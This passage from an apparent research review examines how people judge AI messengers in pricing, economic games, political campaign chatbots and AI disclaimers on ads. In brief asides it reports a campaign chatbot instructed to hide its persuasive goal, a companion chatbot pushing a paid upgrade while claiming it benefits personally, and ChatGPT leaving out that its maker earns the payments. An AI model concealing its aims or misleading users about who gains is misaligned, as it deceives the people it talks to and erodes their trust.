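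The researchers also varied how strongly people inferred an intention by changing the robot's appearance. A service robot with a human body shape and face got more credit for a good offer than a plainly mechanical one, because people attributed stronger intentions to it. By the same logic, a human-like robot should get more blame for a bad offer, so Garvey and colleagues suggest that companies make their AI more human for good news and less human for bad news. Changing the robot's appearance gives better evidence for the role of intentions than a mediation analysis alone, though a face may also make a robot more likeable or novel, which would help with good offers for other reasons.

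Castelo's customers see a company's use of service bots as greedy, while Garvey's customers see no greed in the bot and don't go on to consider the company's motives. The two findings can both be right if people ask different questions in the two situations. Someone served by a robot wonders why the company put it there, and the obvious answer is to save on wages. Someone who gets a surprising price wonders why the price is what it is, and judges whoever announced it. A company would then take some blame for using a bot but escape some of the blame for what the bot does.

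That would be the customer's mistake, and the company would profit from it. Somebody decided that the fare should rise with demand, and the same people gain whether an algorithm or a dispatcher announces the price. Garvey and colleagues call this a blind spot and ask whether it is ethical to use AI to get round customers' resistance to poor offers. In WXYZ's *Chatbots better than humans for delivering bad news, study finds*, Garvey advises consumers to remember that there is "probably somebody behind the scenes" who set up the algorithm and is responsible for the offer.

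His advice suggests an experiment. Half of the passengers who get the tripled fare from an AI would also read that the company's managers chose the pricing rule. If those passengers are as annoyed as the ones who dealt with a human, AI softens bad news only because people forget the deployer. If they are less annoyed, something about the machine itself calms people, even when they know who is responsible.

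### Machines that enforce rules

People who believe machines have nothing to gain should favor AI most in jobs where they worry about corruption. Nyilasy and colleagues based their experiments on this idea, and their participants preferred a bank's AI ethics checker to a human one. The effect also appeared for other companies. Among 259 people who read about an athletic shoe maker, intention to buy averaged 4.88 on a 7-point scale when an AI checked the factories and 4.53 when an executive did. Among 396 Australian students, the AI's lead was 0.50 for a milk company and 0.38 for a T-shirt company. These effects are small to medium, between 0.26 and 0.42 standard deviations, while the bank's was larger, at 0.73.

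The human in these scenarios had a conflict of interest. Participants read that executives' pay depended on profit, and in the shoe experiment the human checker was one of those executives. Unlike the AI, he would earn more by overlooking a violation. The human and the AI therefore differed in personal gain as well as source type, much as the sources did when Lu and colleagues compared an AI with an advocacy group. An outside inspector on a fixed salary would have been a fairer comparison.

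The last experiment by Nyilasy and colleagues comes closer to that. They dropped the word "executive", called the human Everett, and asked 302 Americans whether Everett or an AI would produce more ethical results, on a scale from 0 (the human) to 100 (the AI). When the job was to apply rules the company had already adopted, the average was 46.89, statistically indistinguishable from the midpoint. When the job was to decide what the rules should be, the average was 34.47, clearly in favour of the human.

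The AI's advantage disappeared when the human no longer had a bonus at stake, but the question had also changed from a separate rating to a direct comparison, and either change could be responsible. Participants' explanations fit the average result. People credited AI with having no stake in the outcome, but they didn't always think that was what the job needed. For applying rules, 35% mentioned that an AI has no ulterior motives, and 33% said that moral matters need human feeling or judgement. For making rules, the shares were 18% and 52%.

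### Who gets the machine's money

Money games allow a cleaner test, because the experimenter can tell participants exactly who earns what. In the dictator game, one player receives money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. A purely selfish player would give nothing, so the amount given measures how much the player cares about the other. When the other player is a machine, it is unclear who would receive the money unless the experimenter explains it. Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, reviewed the instructions of 160 earlier studies and found that 132 did not mention what happened to the machine's earnings.

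They then ran the comparison themselves with 1,198 Americans, 899 of whom made decisions. Each person chose 30 times between two ways of dividing money, one better for themselves and one better for their partner, and the researchers paid out one of the 30 choices at random. Some played the dictator game. Others played a version in which the partner first made a move that was either kind or unkind to them. The only difference between the six groups was the partner. This is how often people chose the generous option, in both games together:

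| Partner | Who received the partner's money | Generous choices |
|---|---|---|
| Human | That person | 29.93% |
| Machine | Another participant, not otherwise involved | 24.31% |
| Machine | The programmer | 23.51% |
| Machine | Participants were told nothing | 14.47% |
| Machine | The machine itself | 13.42% |
| Machine | Nobody | 9.36% |

People were much more generous to a machine when they knew that a person would get the money. *Social Preferences Towards Machines and Humans*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that in the dictator game alone, people shared almost twice as much when told that another participant would get the money as when told nothing about who would.

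Changing the recipient from nobody to a person raised generous choices by about 14.5 percentage points, and changing the partner from a machine with a person behind it to a human raised them by about 6 more. The size claim therefore holds here, since who gains matters more than whether the partner is a machine. The strict pathway claim does not hold, because the 6-point difference is statistically significant even though a person gets the money either way. Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that placing a machine between the two people makes the recipient seem further away.

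When people are told nothing about who keeps the machine's earnings, as is usual outside a laboratory, the gap between machine and human partners is about 15.5 points. Telling them that a person benefits closes about 9.4 points of that gap, or roughly 60%. The study didn't include a human partner whose earnings nobody keeps, so it can't show whether the recipient matters as much when the partner is human.

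von Schenk and colleagues also estimated how much weight players put on the partner's money. For a player who is better off than the partner, their model comes down to this, leaving aside any reaction to the partner's earlier move:

satisfaction = (1 − β) × own money + β × partner's money

A player values each £1 the partner gains at β and each £1 of their own at 1 − β, so they will sacrifice up to β / (1 − β) pounds to make the partner £1 richer. A player with a β of 0 cares only about their own money. With a human partner, β was 0.35, so players would give up a little over 50p. With a machine that earned money for a person, β was about 0.25, or around 31p to 33p. When no person was behind the machine, or players had no information about this, β was close to zero.

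People's reactions to kind and unkind moves followed the same pattern. They repaid a machine's kindness about as much as a human's if a person would receive the repayment, and did not repay it otherwise. Customers in Garvey's research similarly gave an AI less credit than a human for a good deal. But rewarding a machine is pointless when no one receives the reward, so the games do not show that players thought the machine's kindness was insincere.

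### Convenient beliefs about the beneficiary

Players who had no information about the machine's earnings guessed in their own favour. When asked afterwards what happened to the money, 41.9% said that nobody received it. von Schenk and colleagues then showed the same instructions to 150 people who were not playing, and only 18.18% said the same. These outsiders were also more likely to think that the experimenter kept the money (21.42% against 3.81%). Players who believe that the money disappears can be selfish without hurting anyone, whereas outsiders have no such reason to believe it.

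The difference is large and unlikely to be chance, but selfishness may have led to the belief, rather than the other way round. Players answered the question after making their choices, so some probably took the money first and found the excuse later. Different research assistants sorted each set of answers, which could also have widened the gap a little. Asking half of the players before the game would help settle which came first, although the question might make them think harder about who was losing out.

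In either case, this complicates the idea of inferred intent, which the models in the earlier experiments treat as an audience's best guess from the evidence. Von Schenk and colleagues' players had the same evidence as the outsiders but reached different conclusions because one conclusion paid better.

Von Schenk and colleagues describe a survey in which 299 people rated their agreement with statements about machines from 0 to 100. The statement that machines need or desire money received an average rating of 25.8, while the statement that machines behave as if they want money because somebody programmed them to received 64.6. Most people can recognize that a machine serves someone's interests, but whether they take this into account seems to depend partly on whether it suits them.

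### When the beneficiary is known and the penalty stays

More recent games name the person behind the AI from the start, and people still judge the AI more harshly. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 1,153 British adults how socially appropriate it would be to give away each possible share of £10 in the dictator game. In one group a person divided the money, and in the other that person had handed the decision to a large language model. The researchers paid participants a bonus for matching the most common answer, in order to measure the social norm rather than personal preference.

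Both groups considered an equal split the most appropriate, but it scored 0.196 lower when the model made it. The scale ran from −1 to 1 with four possible answers, so this is equivalent to about three in ten people moving their answer down one step. The penalty was 0.209 for giving away £4 and about 0.10 for giving nothing. The same person kept the money in both groups, so a different beneficiary can't explain the penalty. Greed can't explain it either, because an equal split isn't greedy. Participants may have thought that someone who leaves such a decision to a machine doesn't care much about the other player, as people also complained about Alex's unedited AI emails.

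In a second experiment, 1,505 Americans judged the ultimatum game, in which the second player can reject the first player's offer and leave both with nothing. They thought it more appropriate to reject a generous offer from a language model than the same offer from a human, by 0.12 to 0.17 points. This agrees with Garvey and colleagues' finding that an AI gets less credit for generosity. Judgments about stingy offers did not differ significantly, whereas Garvey's explanation implies that people should be more lenient toward the AI.

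Other work that Niszczota and Antoniou describe contradicts Garvey. In ultimatum games by Dvorak and colleagues and by Borthakur and colleagues, both from 2025, participants were more likely to reject unfair offers when an AI made them. Borthakur's participants also reported more negative feelings. Attitudes to AI may have hardened since 2022, but the situations also differ. A tripled taxi fare might reflect heavy demand, and a machine can believably report that. An offer of £1 out of £10 can't be excused in the same way. In Niszczota and Antoniou's own games, participants also knew that the AI was working for a particular person, so they could resent that person.

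In the second experiment, when the language model rejected an offer on somebody's behalf, participants considered this about as appropriate as a human's rejection (p = .171). They accepted the machine as a rule enforcer but did not prefer it, much like the participants who compared the AI with Everett.

The AI penalty can also disappear without people learning more about motives. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, used a public goods game, in which players choose how much to pay into a common fund that benefits the whole group. Nearly 2,000 people played, and they cooperated less with partners they believed were machines. Letting players either reward or punish each other raised cooperation with these partners but did not close the gap, while allowing both closed it. Rewards and punishments let people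 influence their partners' behaviour but give no information about who gains. This is a further reason for caution about Castelo's discount, because a remedy can remove a penalty without addressing its cause.

### From customers to readers

The evidence on service and money applies only partly to messages. Customers can judge the coffee they receive, and players see both sums before choosing, but readers often have to rely on the sender. A company can also share its savings from a bot with customers, whereas sharing the savings from an AI-written text would not make the text more believable.

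Knowing who gains from a machine can also push people in opposite directions. Players in the money games became more generous when they learned that a person, either a fellow participant or a researcher, would profit from the machine. Customers in the service experiments became less satisfied when they thought a company was profiting. The players were also choosing to give, while the customers suspected that someone was gaining at their expense. A message is closer to the service case whenever the sender gains from the reader's belief. Revealing that the manufacturer sent the text about flu vaccine should therefore lower trust, even though it gives the machine a human beneficiary.

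The findings on offers may carry over to messages more easily, since many messages contain bad news. A pensioner might be less angry to hear from a chatbot than from a receptionist that a vaccine is no longer free, even if the same manager made the decision. If so, people's reaction to the source would shield the deployer from some of their anger, and accurately labelling the message as AI would help the deployer.

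People who are not told who benefits may make the same assumptions as the players did, and companies rarely tell them. When von Schenk and colleagues asked the companion chatbot Replika whether to buy its paid version, it encouraged the purchase and indicated that it would benefit personally. ChatGPT answered that the payments did not benefit it personally, but did not mention that its maker, OpenAI, earned the money.

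A pensioner who hates needles has a motive to believe that a text about the vaccine came from the manufacturer, because that makes it easy to ignore, while one who wants an appointment has a motive to believe it came from the public health agency. The label "AI-generated" is compatible with both beliefs. An experiment could randomly assign people either to travel for their appointment or to have the injection at home, show everyone the same labelled text, and ask who probably sent it. If the travellers name the manufacturer more often, readers' suspicions about a sender depend partly on how much trouble believing the message would cause them.

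## Campaign outreach that varied both the aim and the messenger

People who get an AI-labelled message have to guess what the sender wants. In early 2026, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch told people whether a human or an AI would contact them, and whether the contact would try to change their mind. They varied the two independently, so their results can show how much each one matters.

### What participants read

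They ran the experiment in the UK in February and in the US in March, with 1,800 adults in each country. Participants first named a political or social issue that mattered to them personally, most often the economy, immigration, healthcare or climate change. On average, they rated its importance 6.22 out of 7 in the UK and 6.46 in the US. Then they imagined that a campaign on the other side of the issue had contacted them.

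Each participant read one of four descriptions. In the informing version, a campaigner shares information and answers questions about the campaign's positions, "leaving it to you what to do with this information". In the persuading version, the campaigner tries to change the participant's opinion, uses "persuasion techniques" and adapts the arguments to whatever the participant says. The other two descriptions replace the campaigner with "an AI campaign chatbot" but are otherwise the same.

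The informing and persuading versions therefore differ much more than the human and AI versions, which differ by a few words. The persuading text adds techniques and tailoring, and the informing text adds a reassurance. A bare statement that the campaign wanted to persuade would probably have put people off less.

Participants answered 17 questions on 7-point scales, which the researchers combined into six ratings: interest in taking part, threat to freedom, acceptability, benefit to public debate, intention to avoid campaigns that commonly work this way, and opinion of an organisation that commonly works this way. The last rating included whether participants thought such an organisation was untrustworthy and harmed the causes it supports.

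### Why an open attempt to persuade puts people off

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expected the aim and the messenger to cause resistance for different reasons. They expected the aim to cause it through reactance, which Steindl, Jonas and colleagues define in *Understanding Psychological Reactance* as the motivation to regain a freedom after losing it or feeling it threatened. Jack Brehm proposed the idea in 1966, partly to explain why children sometimes do the opposite of what they are told.

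Reynolds-Tylus (2019) explains in *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication* that the freedoms in reactance theory include attitudes as well as actions. Trying to change someone's mind therefore threatens a freedom, however good the arguments are. Reactance should grow with the importance of the freedom, so it should be strong on an issue that people have picked as their own. They can restore the freedom directly, for example by refusing a flu vaccination after reading a message in favour of it, or indirectly, by thinking less of the source. In the indirect case, a campaign that openly tries to persuade would damage its own reputation.

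People can also feel that a machine threatens their freedom. In *Polite But Boring?* (2026), participants rated the threat to their freedom at 2.75 when a chatbot gave blunt feedback and 2.00 when it was polite. Both groups heard from a chatbot, so the difference came from how it spoke.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expected people to judge whether the messenger was appropriate. People can take a human campaigner's visit as a sign of conviction, even when it is also a tactic, and can hold the campaigner to account for what was said. If people expect conviction and accountability in political conversation, a chatbot should seem out of place even when it only answers questions.

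### The two penalties

The table shows how much each feature changed the average rating. The columns for persuading show the difference between persuading and informing, averaged over human and AI messengers. The columns for AI show the difference between an AI and a human messenger, averaged over the two aims.

| Rating (1 to 7) | US: persuading | US: AI | UK: persuading | UK: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
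| Interest in taking part | −0.18 (n.s.) | +0.02 (n.s.) | −0.23 | −0.03 (n.s.) |
| Threat to freedom | +0.87 | +0.19 | +0.79 | +0.27 |
| Acceptability | −0.50 | −0.58 | −0.57 | −0.55 |
| Benefit to public debate | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.31 | −0.31 |
| Avoiding such campaigns | +0.42 | +0.38 | +0.56 | +0.50 |
| Bad opinion of the organisation | +0.38 | +0.55 | +0.40 | +0.48 |

Apart from the three entries marked n.s. (not significant), every difference is significant and unfavourable.

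The aim clearly mattered more than the messenger for only one rating, threat to freedom. Its effect on that rating was more than four times as large as the messenger's in the US and about three times as large in the UK. The wording contributed to this result, because the informing text includes a promise to leave the decision to the participant, and one of the questions is whether the outreach "tried to make a decision for me".

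For the four ratings below it in the table, the penalties for persuading and for using AI are about the same size. They average 0.40 points for persuading and 0.49 for using AI in the US, and 0.46 for both in the UK. Using AI lowered ratings of the organisation more than trying to persuade did, by 0.55 points compared with 0.38 in the US and 0.48 compared with 0.40 in the UK. The published intervals imply that even the US gap just misses statistical significance, so the safer conclusion is that using a chatbot hurts a campaign's reputation about as much as openly trying to change people's minds.

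Jungherr and Rauchfleisch attribute these results to two separate reactions, resentment at being persuaded and a sense that using machines is improper. When they analyzed one of the acceptability questions separately, whether this kind of outreach "is not how campaigns should operate", AI had a larger effect than persuasion, at 0.37 against 0.21 standard deviations in the US and 0.36 against 0.28 in the UK. For threat to freedom, persuasion had the larger effect, at 0.53 against 0.11 in the US and 0.51 against 0.17 in the UK.

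This fits the numbers, but the comparison was not planned in advance, and the UK difference on the question about how campaigns should operate is small. The answers could also reflect a judgement about motive. Someone might think that campaigns shouldn't use chatbots because a campaign that does can't be bothered to send a person. Schilke and Reimann's idea of legitimacy made it similarly hard to tell a broken norm from a suspected lack of commitment.

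The evidence that reactance causes the persuasion penalty is also incomplete. According to Reynolds-Tylus, researchers now measure reactance as a blend of anger and negative thoughts, and treat the feeling of threat as the step before it. The campaign experiment measured only the feeling of threat. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured anger and negative thoughts in their later chatbot experiment. Participants who saw the chatbot's aim and instructions argued against it more in their heads (0.49 points on a 7-point scale), but their anger hardly changed (0.13, not significant) and stayed close to the bottom of the scale. They seem to have noticed the attempt and become more critical without getting very angry, which fits persuasion knowledge better than full reactance.

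### Why the penalties did not amplify each other

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch saw reasons to expect either a larger or a smaller AI penalty when the aim is to persuade. Before collecting the data, they predicted a larger one, because a machine that tries to persuade seems especially manipulative. In their pretest, the AI penalty had been 0.35 points for informing and 0.75 for persuading. They chose a sample large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of that size between the two penalties.

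The main experiment went the other way. The UK ratings of the organisation are the clearest example. In the statistical model, P is −0.5 for informing and +0.5 for persuading, and A is −0.5 for a human and +0.5 for an AI. The average bad opinion of the organisation is then:

rating = 4.53 + 0.40 × P + 0.48 × A − 0.30 × P × A

The AI penalty is the change in the rating when A goes from −0.5 to +0.5, which is 0.48 − 0.30 × P. For informing outreach that is 0.48 + 0.15 = 0.63, and for persuading outreach it is 0.48 − 0.15 = 0.33. The penalty of 0.48 in the first table is the average of these two numbers. The model gives these four ratings:

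| Bad opinion of the organisation, UK | Informing | Persuading | Persuasion penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human campaigner | 4.02 | 4.57 | 0.55 |
| AI chatbot | 4.65 | 4.90 | 0.25 |
| AI penalty | 0.63 | 0.33 | |

The persuading chatbot scored 4.90, the worst of the four. This was 0.30 below the 5.20 it would have scored if the two penalties had added up (4.02 + 0.55 + 0.63). If the penalties had amplified each other, it would have scored above 5.20.

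This fits the other possibility, in which the second penalty has a smaller effect when the first is already present. One reason Jungherr and Rauchfleisch give is that people forming an impression tend to average what they learn rather than add it up. If persuasion alone would make someone rate an organisation at 5 and AI alone would do the same, the two together might still produce a 5. The scale allowed for worse ratings, since even the worst average was about 2 points below the maximum.

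They also try to explain why four of the six interactions were significant in the UK and none in the US, though this difference between the countries may not exist. They suggest that Americans may be used to persuasion because their campaigns are longer and contact voters more often, while British voters reject it more categorically and have less goodwill left to lose when the persuader is a machine. But the published intervals imply that the countries don't differ significantly on any of the six ratings, and all twelve interactions, six in each country, point towards smaller combined penalties. For the organisation, the interaction was −0.13 in the US (95% interval −0.38 to 0.11) and −0.30 in the UK (−0.52 to −0.08). The simplest reading is that the two penalties overlap modestly in both countries, and that 1,800 people per country are barely enough to detect it.

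### Intent and source both count

These results count against the claim that people judge by intent rather than source. Among the ratings where people penalized both the use of AI and the attempt to persuade, the penalty for persuasion was larger only for threat to freedom. A British campaign that used a chatbot only to answer questions got a bad-opinion score of 4.65, slightly worse than the 4.57 for a campaign that sent a human to change people's minds. In the US, the scores were 4.50 and 4.33.

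The pathway claim, that the AI penalty disappears once people know the intent, does no better. This is how much worse people rated the AI than the human under each stated aim:

| AI penalty | US: informing | US: persuading | UK: informing | UK: persuading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to freedom | 0.27 | 0.10 (n.s.) | 0.40 | 0.15 (n.s.) |
| Acceptability | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Benefit to public debate | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.12 (n.s.) |
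| Avoiding such campaigns | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Bad opinion of the organisation | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.33 |

The AI penalty is largest when the stated aim is harmless, when it is also significant for all five ratings. A group might therefore lose more goodwill by using a chatbot instead of human canvassers when it wants to explain a ballot measure neutrally than when it wants to win votes.

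General attitudes to AI explain some of the penalty. Before reading about the campaign, participants said whether they thought AI would destroy jobs, take over decisions, escalate wars or threaten humanity. In the UK, each extra point of worry on a 7-point scale added 0.17 to the AI penalty on the organisation. People one standard deviation more worried than average penalised it by about 0.67, and those one standard deviation less worried by about 0.27. None of these questions was about a campaign or its motives, so part of the participants' objection seems to predate the study.

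In the US, the AI penalty also varied with feelings about the deployer's side. Americans who felt warmer towards people who disagreed with them on their chosen issue showed a smaller penalty on four of the six ratings. The British results showed almost no such pattern. Researchers did not randomly assign either attitude, so other differences between people could explain these patterns.

These results seem to conflict with the finding by Lu and colleagues that people feel more open to an opposing argument when it comes from an AI. But the arguments in that research came from ChatGPT, Bard or PaLM 2 with no apparent sponsor, while the chatbot here represents a campaign that participants already disagree with, so they are unlikely to see it as having no stake in the matter. Lu and colleagues also asked people about an argument they had read, whereas Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked about a practice.

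### Whether "informing" settles what people suspect

Defenders of the pathway claim can reply that participants didn't believe the harmless aim. The campaign opposed them on an issue they cared about, so it had an obvious reason to choose its information selectively. At the end of the survey, only 60.0% of Americans and 54.3% of Britons in the informing groups recalled that the outreach was meant to inform, while 85.2% and 87.2% in the persuading groups recalled that it was meant to persuade.

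If people trusted the stated aim less when it came from a chatbot, some of the AI penalty would come from people suspecting an attempt to persuade them. That would also explain why the AI penalty is smaller for persuading outreach, where the campaign is open about its aim. The recall figures don't settle whether people trusted the chatbot's stated aim less, because they combine the human and AI versions.

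The UK ratings can test an extreme version of this reply, in which everybody assumes that a campaign's chatbot is out to persuade, whatever the description promises, and dislikes it only for that reason. An informing chatbot should then damage the organisation as much as a human persuader does, and their scores are close, at 4.65 and 4.57. An openly persuading chatbot should also score 4.57, because it has the same known aim as the human, but it scored 4.90. The 0.33 difference is significant, and the equivalent figure in the US is 0.49. Suspicion of a hidden attempt to persuade might explain up to half of the UK's AI penalty on informing outreach, but not all of it.

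Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also checked whether poor recall had distorted the comparison. They estimated the penalties for people whose answers matched the description they had read, using a method that in effect divides each penalty by the share of people who noticed the difference. In the US, the penalties on the organisation rose to 0.74 for persuading and 0.87 for AI, and those on acceptability rose to 0.97 and 0.92, so the two penalties stayed about equal. The method assumes that the descriptions had no effect on people who couldn't recall them later. This is probably not quite true, since someone can react to a sentence and then forget it after 17 questions.

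The reply is stronger for the other parts of a deployer's intent. The descriptions state whether the campaign wants to inform or persuade, but not whether its information is honest, whether anyone checks what the chatbot tells people, or why the campaign chose a chatbot. Participants could have concluded that it wanted to save money or to contact millions of people without recruiting volunteers who believed in the cause. Castelo and colleagues found that customers stopped rating a bot lower once they shared in the savings, but the descriptions gave these participants no comparable reason to think better of the campaign.

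People may resist a message when they suspect that the sender stands to gain. In *The Dynamic Reactance Interaction*, about 200 people took the role of a doctor or a patient, and patients reported the most reactance when their doctor had a vested interest in the treatment. The doctor also imposed the treatment, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the vested interest from the effect of the pressure. Still, the result suggests that describing the aim in reassuring terms may not help much if people think the other side stands to gain.

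Jungherr and Rauchfleisch could test this by adding a sentence that gives the campaign's reason for using a chatbot, such as "The campaign has no volunteers in your area" or "The campaign wanted to cut its costs". If the sentence about volunteers removed most of the AI penalty, inferred intent would explain the penalty after all. If neither sentence changed it much, an objection to machines in politics would be the better explanation. They would also need to give the same reasons for using paid human callers, since people might dislike cost-cutting in any form.

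### Described outreach and real outreach

Participants read three or four sentences, spent about 20 seconds on the page and never received a message. Imagined situations do produce real reactions, though. Steindl and colleagues describe experiments in which people's heart rates rose when they imagined that someone had barred them from viewing a flat they might have wanted to rent.

The later experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr provides a partial check, since British adults in it actually talked to a campaign's chatbot and then answered the same questions about the campaign. Disclosing the chatbot's aim and instructions worsened their opinion of the organisation by 0.35 points, close to the 0.40-point effect of a persuasive aim in the UK descriptions. Ratings were much more favourable overall, averaging 3.58 compared with 4.53 (lower is better). This may not be due to the conversation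 itself, because participants cared less about the policies in the later experiment and the campaign did not always oppose their views. The persuasion penalty appears in real conversations too, although the disclosure also revealed that the chatbot had instructions to hide its goal, which would make any campaign look worse.

That experiment can't check the AI penalty in the same way, because nobody in it talked to a human. Adding an AI label changed opinions of the organisation by only 0.04 points, but nearly all participants already knew they were talking to a chatbot.

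Interest in taking part barely depended on the messenger in either country, which is the most puzzling result. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that few people want to discuss an issue they care deeply about with any opponent, so interest was already low. But it averaged 3.58 in the US and 3.80 in the UK, just below the middle of the scale, so it had more room to fall than this explanation implies. A chatbot may instead attract some people and repel others. British participants who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more interested in talking to the AI, perhaps because disagreeing with a machine isn't awkward.

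Being interested in one conversation also seems to differ from accepting the routine use of AI, because the same participants were more inclined to ignore or block campaigns that commonly used it. A campaign that only counted replies to its chatbot would see no drop in replies and might miss the damage to its reputation.

The practical effect of that damage is uncertain because participants judged "an organization using this approach", not a party they knew. Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2024) found in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* that even deceptive uses of AI, which people see as breaking the rules, barely lowered the favourability of real parties.

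The choice of issues probably made the effect of intent larger relative to the effect of using AI. Reactance grows with the importance of the threatened opinion, so the persuasion penalty should be smaller on issues people care less about. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expect the AI penalty to depend less on importance, because they see it as a judgement about who should conduct political conversations. If they are right, a campaign on a minor local issue would face a smaller persuasion penalty than the one found here, but about the same AI penalty.

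## Disclaimers on political advertisements

Viewers of a political advertisement usually know that the sponsor wants to persuade them, but they have to guess how it used AI. A "Made with AI" label would be accurate whether a campaign cloned its own candidate's voice, with permission, to save a trip to the studio or made a video of the opponent saying something he never said.

### Who loses when the disclaimer appears

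In 2024, a team at New York University's Center on Technology Policy tested disclaimers taken from state laws. Scott Brennen, who led the team, describes the experiment in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). Participants watched two ads for invented candidates for county commission, an elected local board. Some ads seemed to come from a Republican, some from a Democrat and some from a candidate with no clear party. An ad carried one of two disclaimers or none:

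- Florida's attributes the video "in whole or in part" to generative artificial intelligence.
- Michigan's says that it was "manipulated by technical means and depicts speech or conduct that did not occur".

Florida's disclaimer is a process label. Michigan's disclaimer is close to a harm label and doesn't mention AI, and the state requires it only on deceptive uses. Viewers who saw Michigan's disclaimer mostly suspected ordinary video editing, as did viewers who saw no disclaimer.

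Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads* describes a study of about a thousand people. AI disclaimers made viewers rate the candidate promoted in an ad as less trustworthy and less appealing. In attack ads, viewers rated the attacker lower but didn't change their rating of the target. The effects were small, partly because many people missed the disclaimer. Up to 37% didn't recall seeing anything about AI.

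When an attack ad carried a disclaimer, viewers thought worse of the attacker but no better of the target. If they had taken the disclaimer as a warning that the charges might be false, they should have thought better of the target. This points to doubt about the deployer, whereas most of the evidence on headlines pointed to doubt about the content. The result isn't conclusive, because viewers rated attacker and target about equally without a disclaimer. The attack may therefore have done the target no damage for a disclaimer to undo.

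The drop also depended on party, in a way Brennen's team had not predicted. Disclaimers lowered viewers' ratings of candidates from their own party or no party, but not of candidates from the other party. Brennen's explanation is that viewers already rated opposing candidates so low that a disclaimer could hardly lower them further. He came up with this after seeing the result, and if the groups were equal in size, only about 110 people saw each combination of disclaimer and party, so I'd wait for a replication.

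### A disclaimer on an ad made without AI

The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) later tested the effect of the disclaimer separately from the effect of AI content. According to *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*, in the consultants' trade magazine Campaigns & Elections, the foundation made two versions of an ad for a fictional mayoral candidate, with the same script. One contained no AI content, and the other used AI to generate the candidate's voice and facial expressions. Viewers saw one version, with or without the sentence "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence", and recorded their reactions moment by moment.

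Approval fell sharply as soon as the disclaimer appeared, and viewers became more sceptical even when the ad contained no AI content. They also became more attentive. Disclaimers in larger type reduced trust in the ad more, while many viewers overlooked those in smaller type. People familiar with AI were less likely to report losing trust.

Human journalists' headlines also lost credibility when they were wrongly labelled as AI-generated. The foundation chose its disclaimer as the most generic wording that state laws require, but it includes "manipulated", which lowered belief in pictures almost twice as much as "AI-Generated" in the first experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues. On the ad without AI, the disclaimer was a false accusation, so a loss of trust is unsurprising. The magazine doesn't report the number of viewers or the size of the drop, so the main finding is the direction of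 the effect.

TV Technology's *Study: AI Labeling Does Not Hurt Video Ad Performance* reports no such loss for other advertisers. The research firm MediaScience tried four ways of labelling video ads as AI-generated. More viewers realised that AI had made the ads, but no performance measure declined. This may be because viewers expect commercials to be staged and care less about how they are made, or because a plain AI label is milder than one that mentions manipulation.

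### The consultants' interest in the result

In 2024, the AAPC opposed a proposed rule from the Federal Communications Commission, the American broadcasting regulator, that would have required ads to disclose any AI-generated content. It objected that the notice would take up about four seconds of a thirty-second ad and risked "poisoning the well" with the audience. Its foundation later tested a disclaimer and found roughly the effect on audiences that the AAPC had warned about.

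The AAPC now uses the finding to argue against generic labels. In its *Meaningful Disclosure Framework*, it tells members to consider whether an ad makes an argument or manufactures evidence, and never to distribute fabricated evidence, labelled or not. In doubtful cases it recommends words such as "Dramatization" or "Re-enactment". These would help viewers tell a staged scene from a forged recording, but the consultant who made the ad decides which word applies. The mock ad, as Campaigns & Elections describes it, carried only a generic label, so it provides no evidence that the alternatives reduce trust less.

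Consultants save time and money by using AI, so they gain if lawmakers conclude that disclaimers do harm. In the association's 2026 survey, 59% said they used AI at least weekly, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026). A majority of the members surveyed also supported additional regulation, but they were split over who should write the rules (AAPC, 2026).

The New York University experiment also found a penalty, so the foundation's result is less likely to come from its interest alone. However, CSMaP's *When it Comes to Understanding AI’s Impact on Elections* describes how the university's researchers and the association built an archive of AI campaign material together.

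The association's best argument, which doesn't depend on its study, is a hypothetical in its 2024 filing. In it, one campaign uses AI to touch up its candidate's hair colour, and another attacks him with misleading stock photographs and deceptive editing but no AI. Only the first ad would need the notice, though it is harmless.

### Judging a use of AI

Voters do tell harmless uses from deceptive ones when somebody describes the use. Jungherr and colleagues gave 1,199 Americans short descriptions of AI in campaigns in April 2024. There were fifteen uses, five each for running the campaign, reaching voters and deceiving people. These are the shares who agreed that a use worried them, and that it was not how campaigns should act:

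| Use of AI | Worrying | Not how campaigns should act |
|---|---|---|
| Planning routes for volunteers who knock on doors | 50% | 48% |
| Making funny or fantastic pictures of one's own candidate | 56% | 57% |
| Tailoring digital ads to each viewer | 64% | 58% |
| Running characters that talk to voters for the campaign | 68% | 64% |
| Making robocalls that pose as the candidate or a volunteer | 69% | 64% |
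| Faking videos, pictures or recordings of opponents | 72% | 68% |
| Inventing supporters on social media | 76% | 70% |

The pictures of one's own candidate and the fakes of opponents use similar technology for different purposes, and 11 percentage points more people considered the fakes a breach of norms. Across all fifteen uses, people rated deception 0.43 points worse than outreach and 0.46 points worse than operations on the 7-point scale for norms, differences of only about a quarter of a standard deviation.

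Purpose doesn't fully explain the objections in the table. Nearly half of the participants objected even to planning volunteers' routes. The talking characters drew almost as many objections as the fraudulent robocalls, although nothing in their description was deceptive except that they looked and sounded very real. The survey also didn't cover people doing the same things without AI, so it can't show how many participants would object to a video editor who forged a speech by hand.

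In the second study, 1,985 Americans read about campaigns using AI for deception, operations or outreach, or read nothing. The deception group agreed most strongly that using AI "is not how political campaigns should act". Agreement was 1.41 points lower in the operations group, 1.62 points lower in the outreach group and 0.65 points lower in the group that read nothing.

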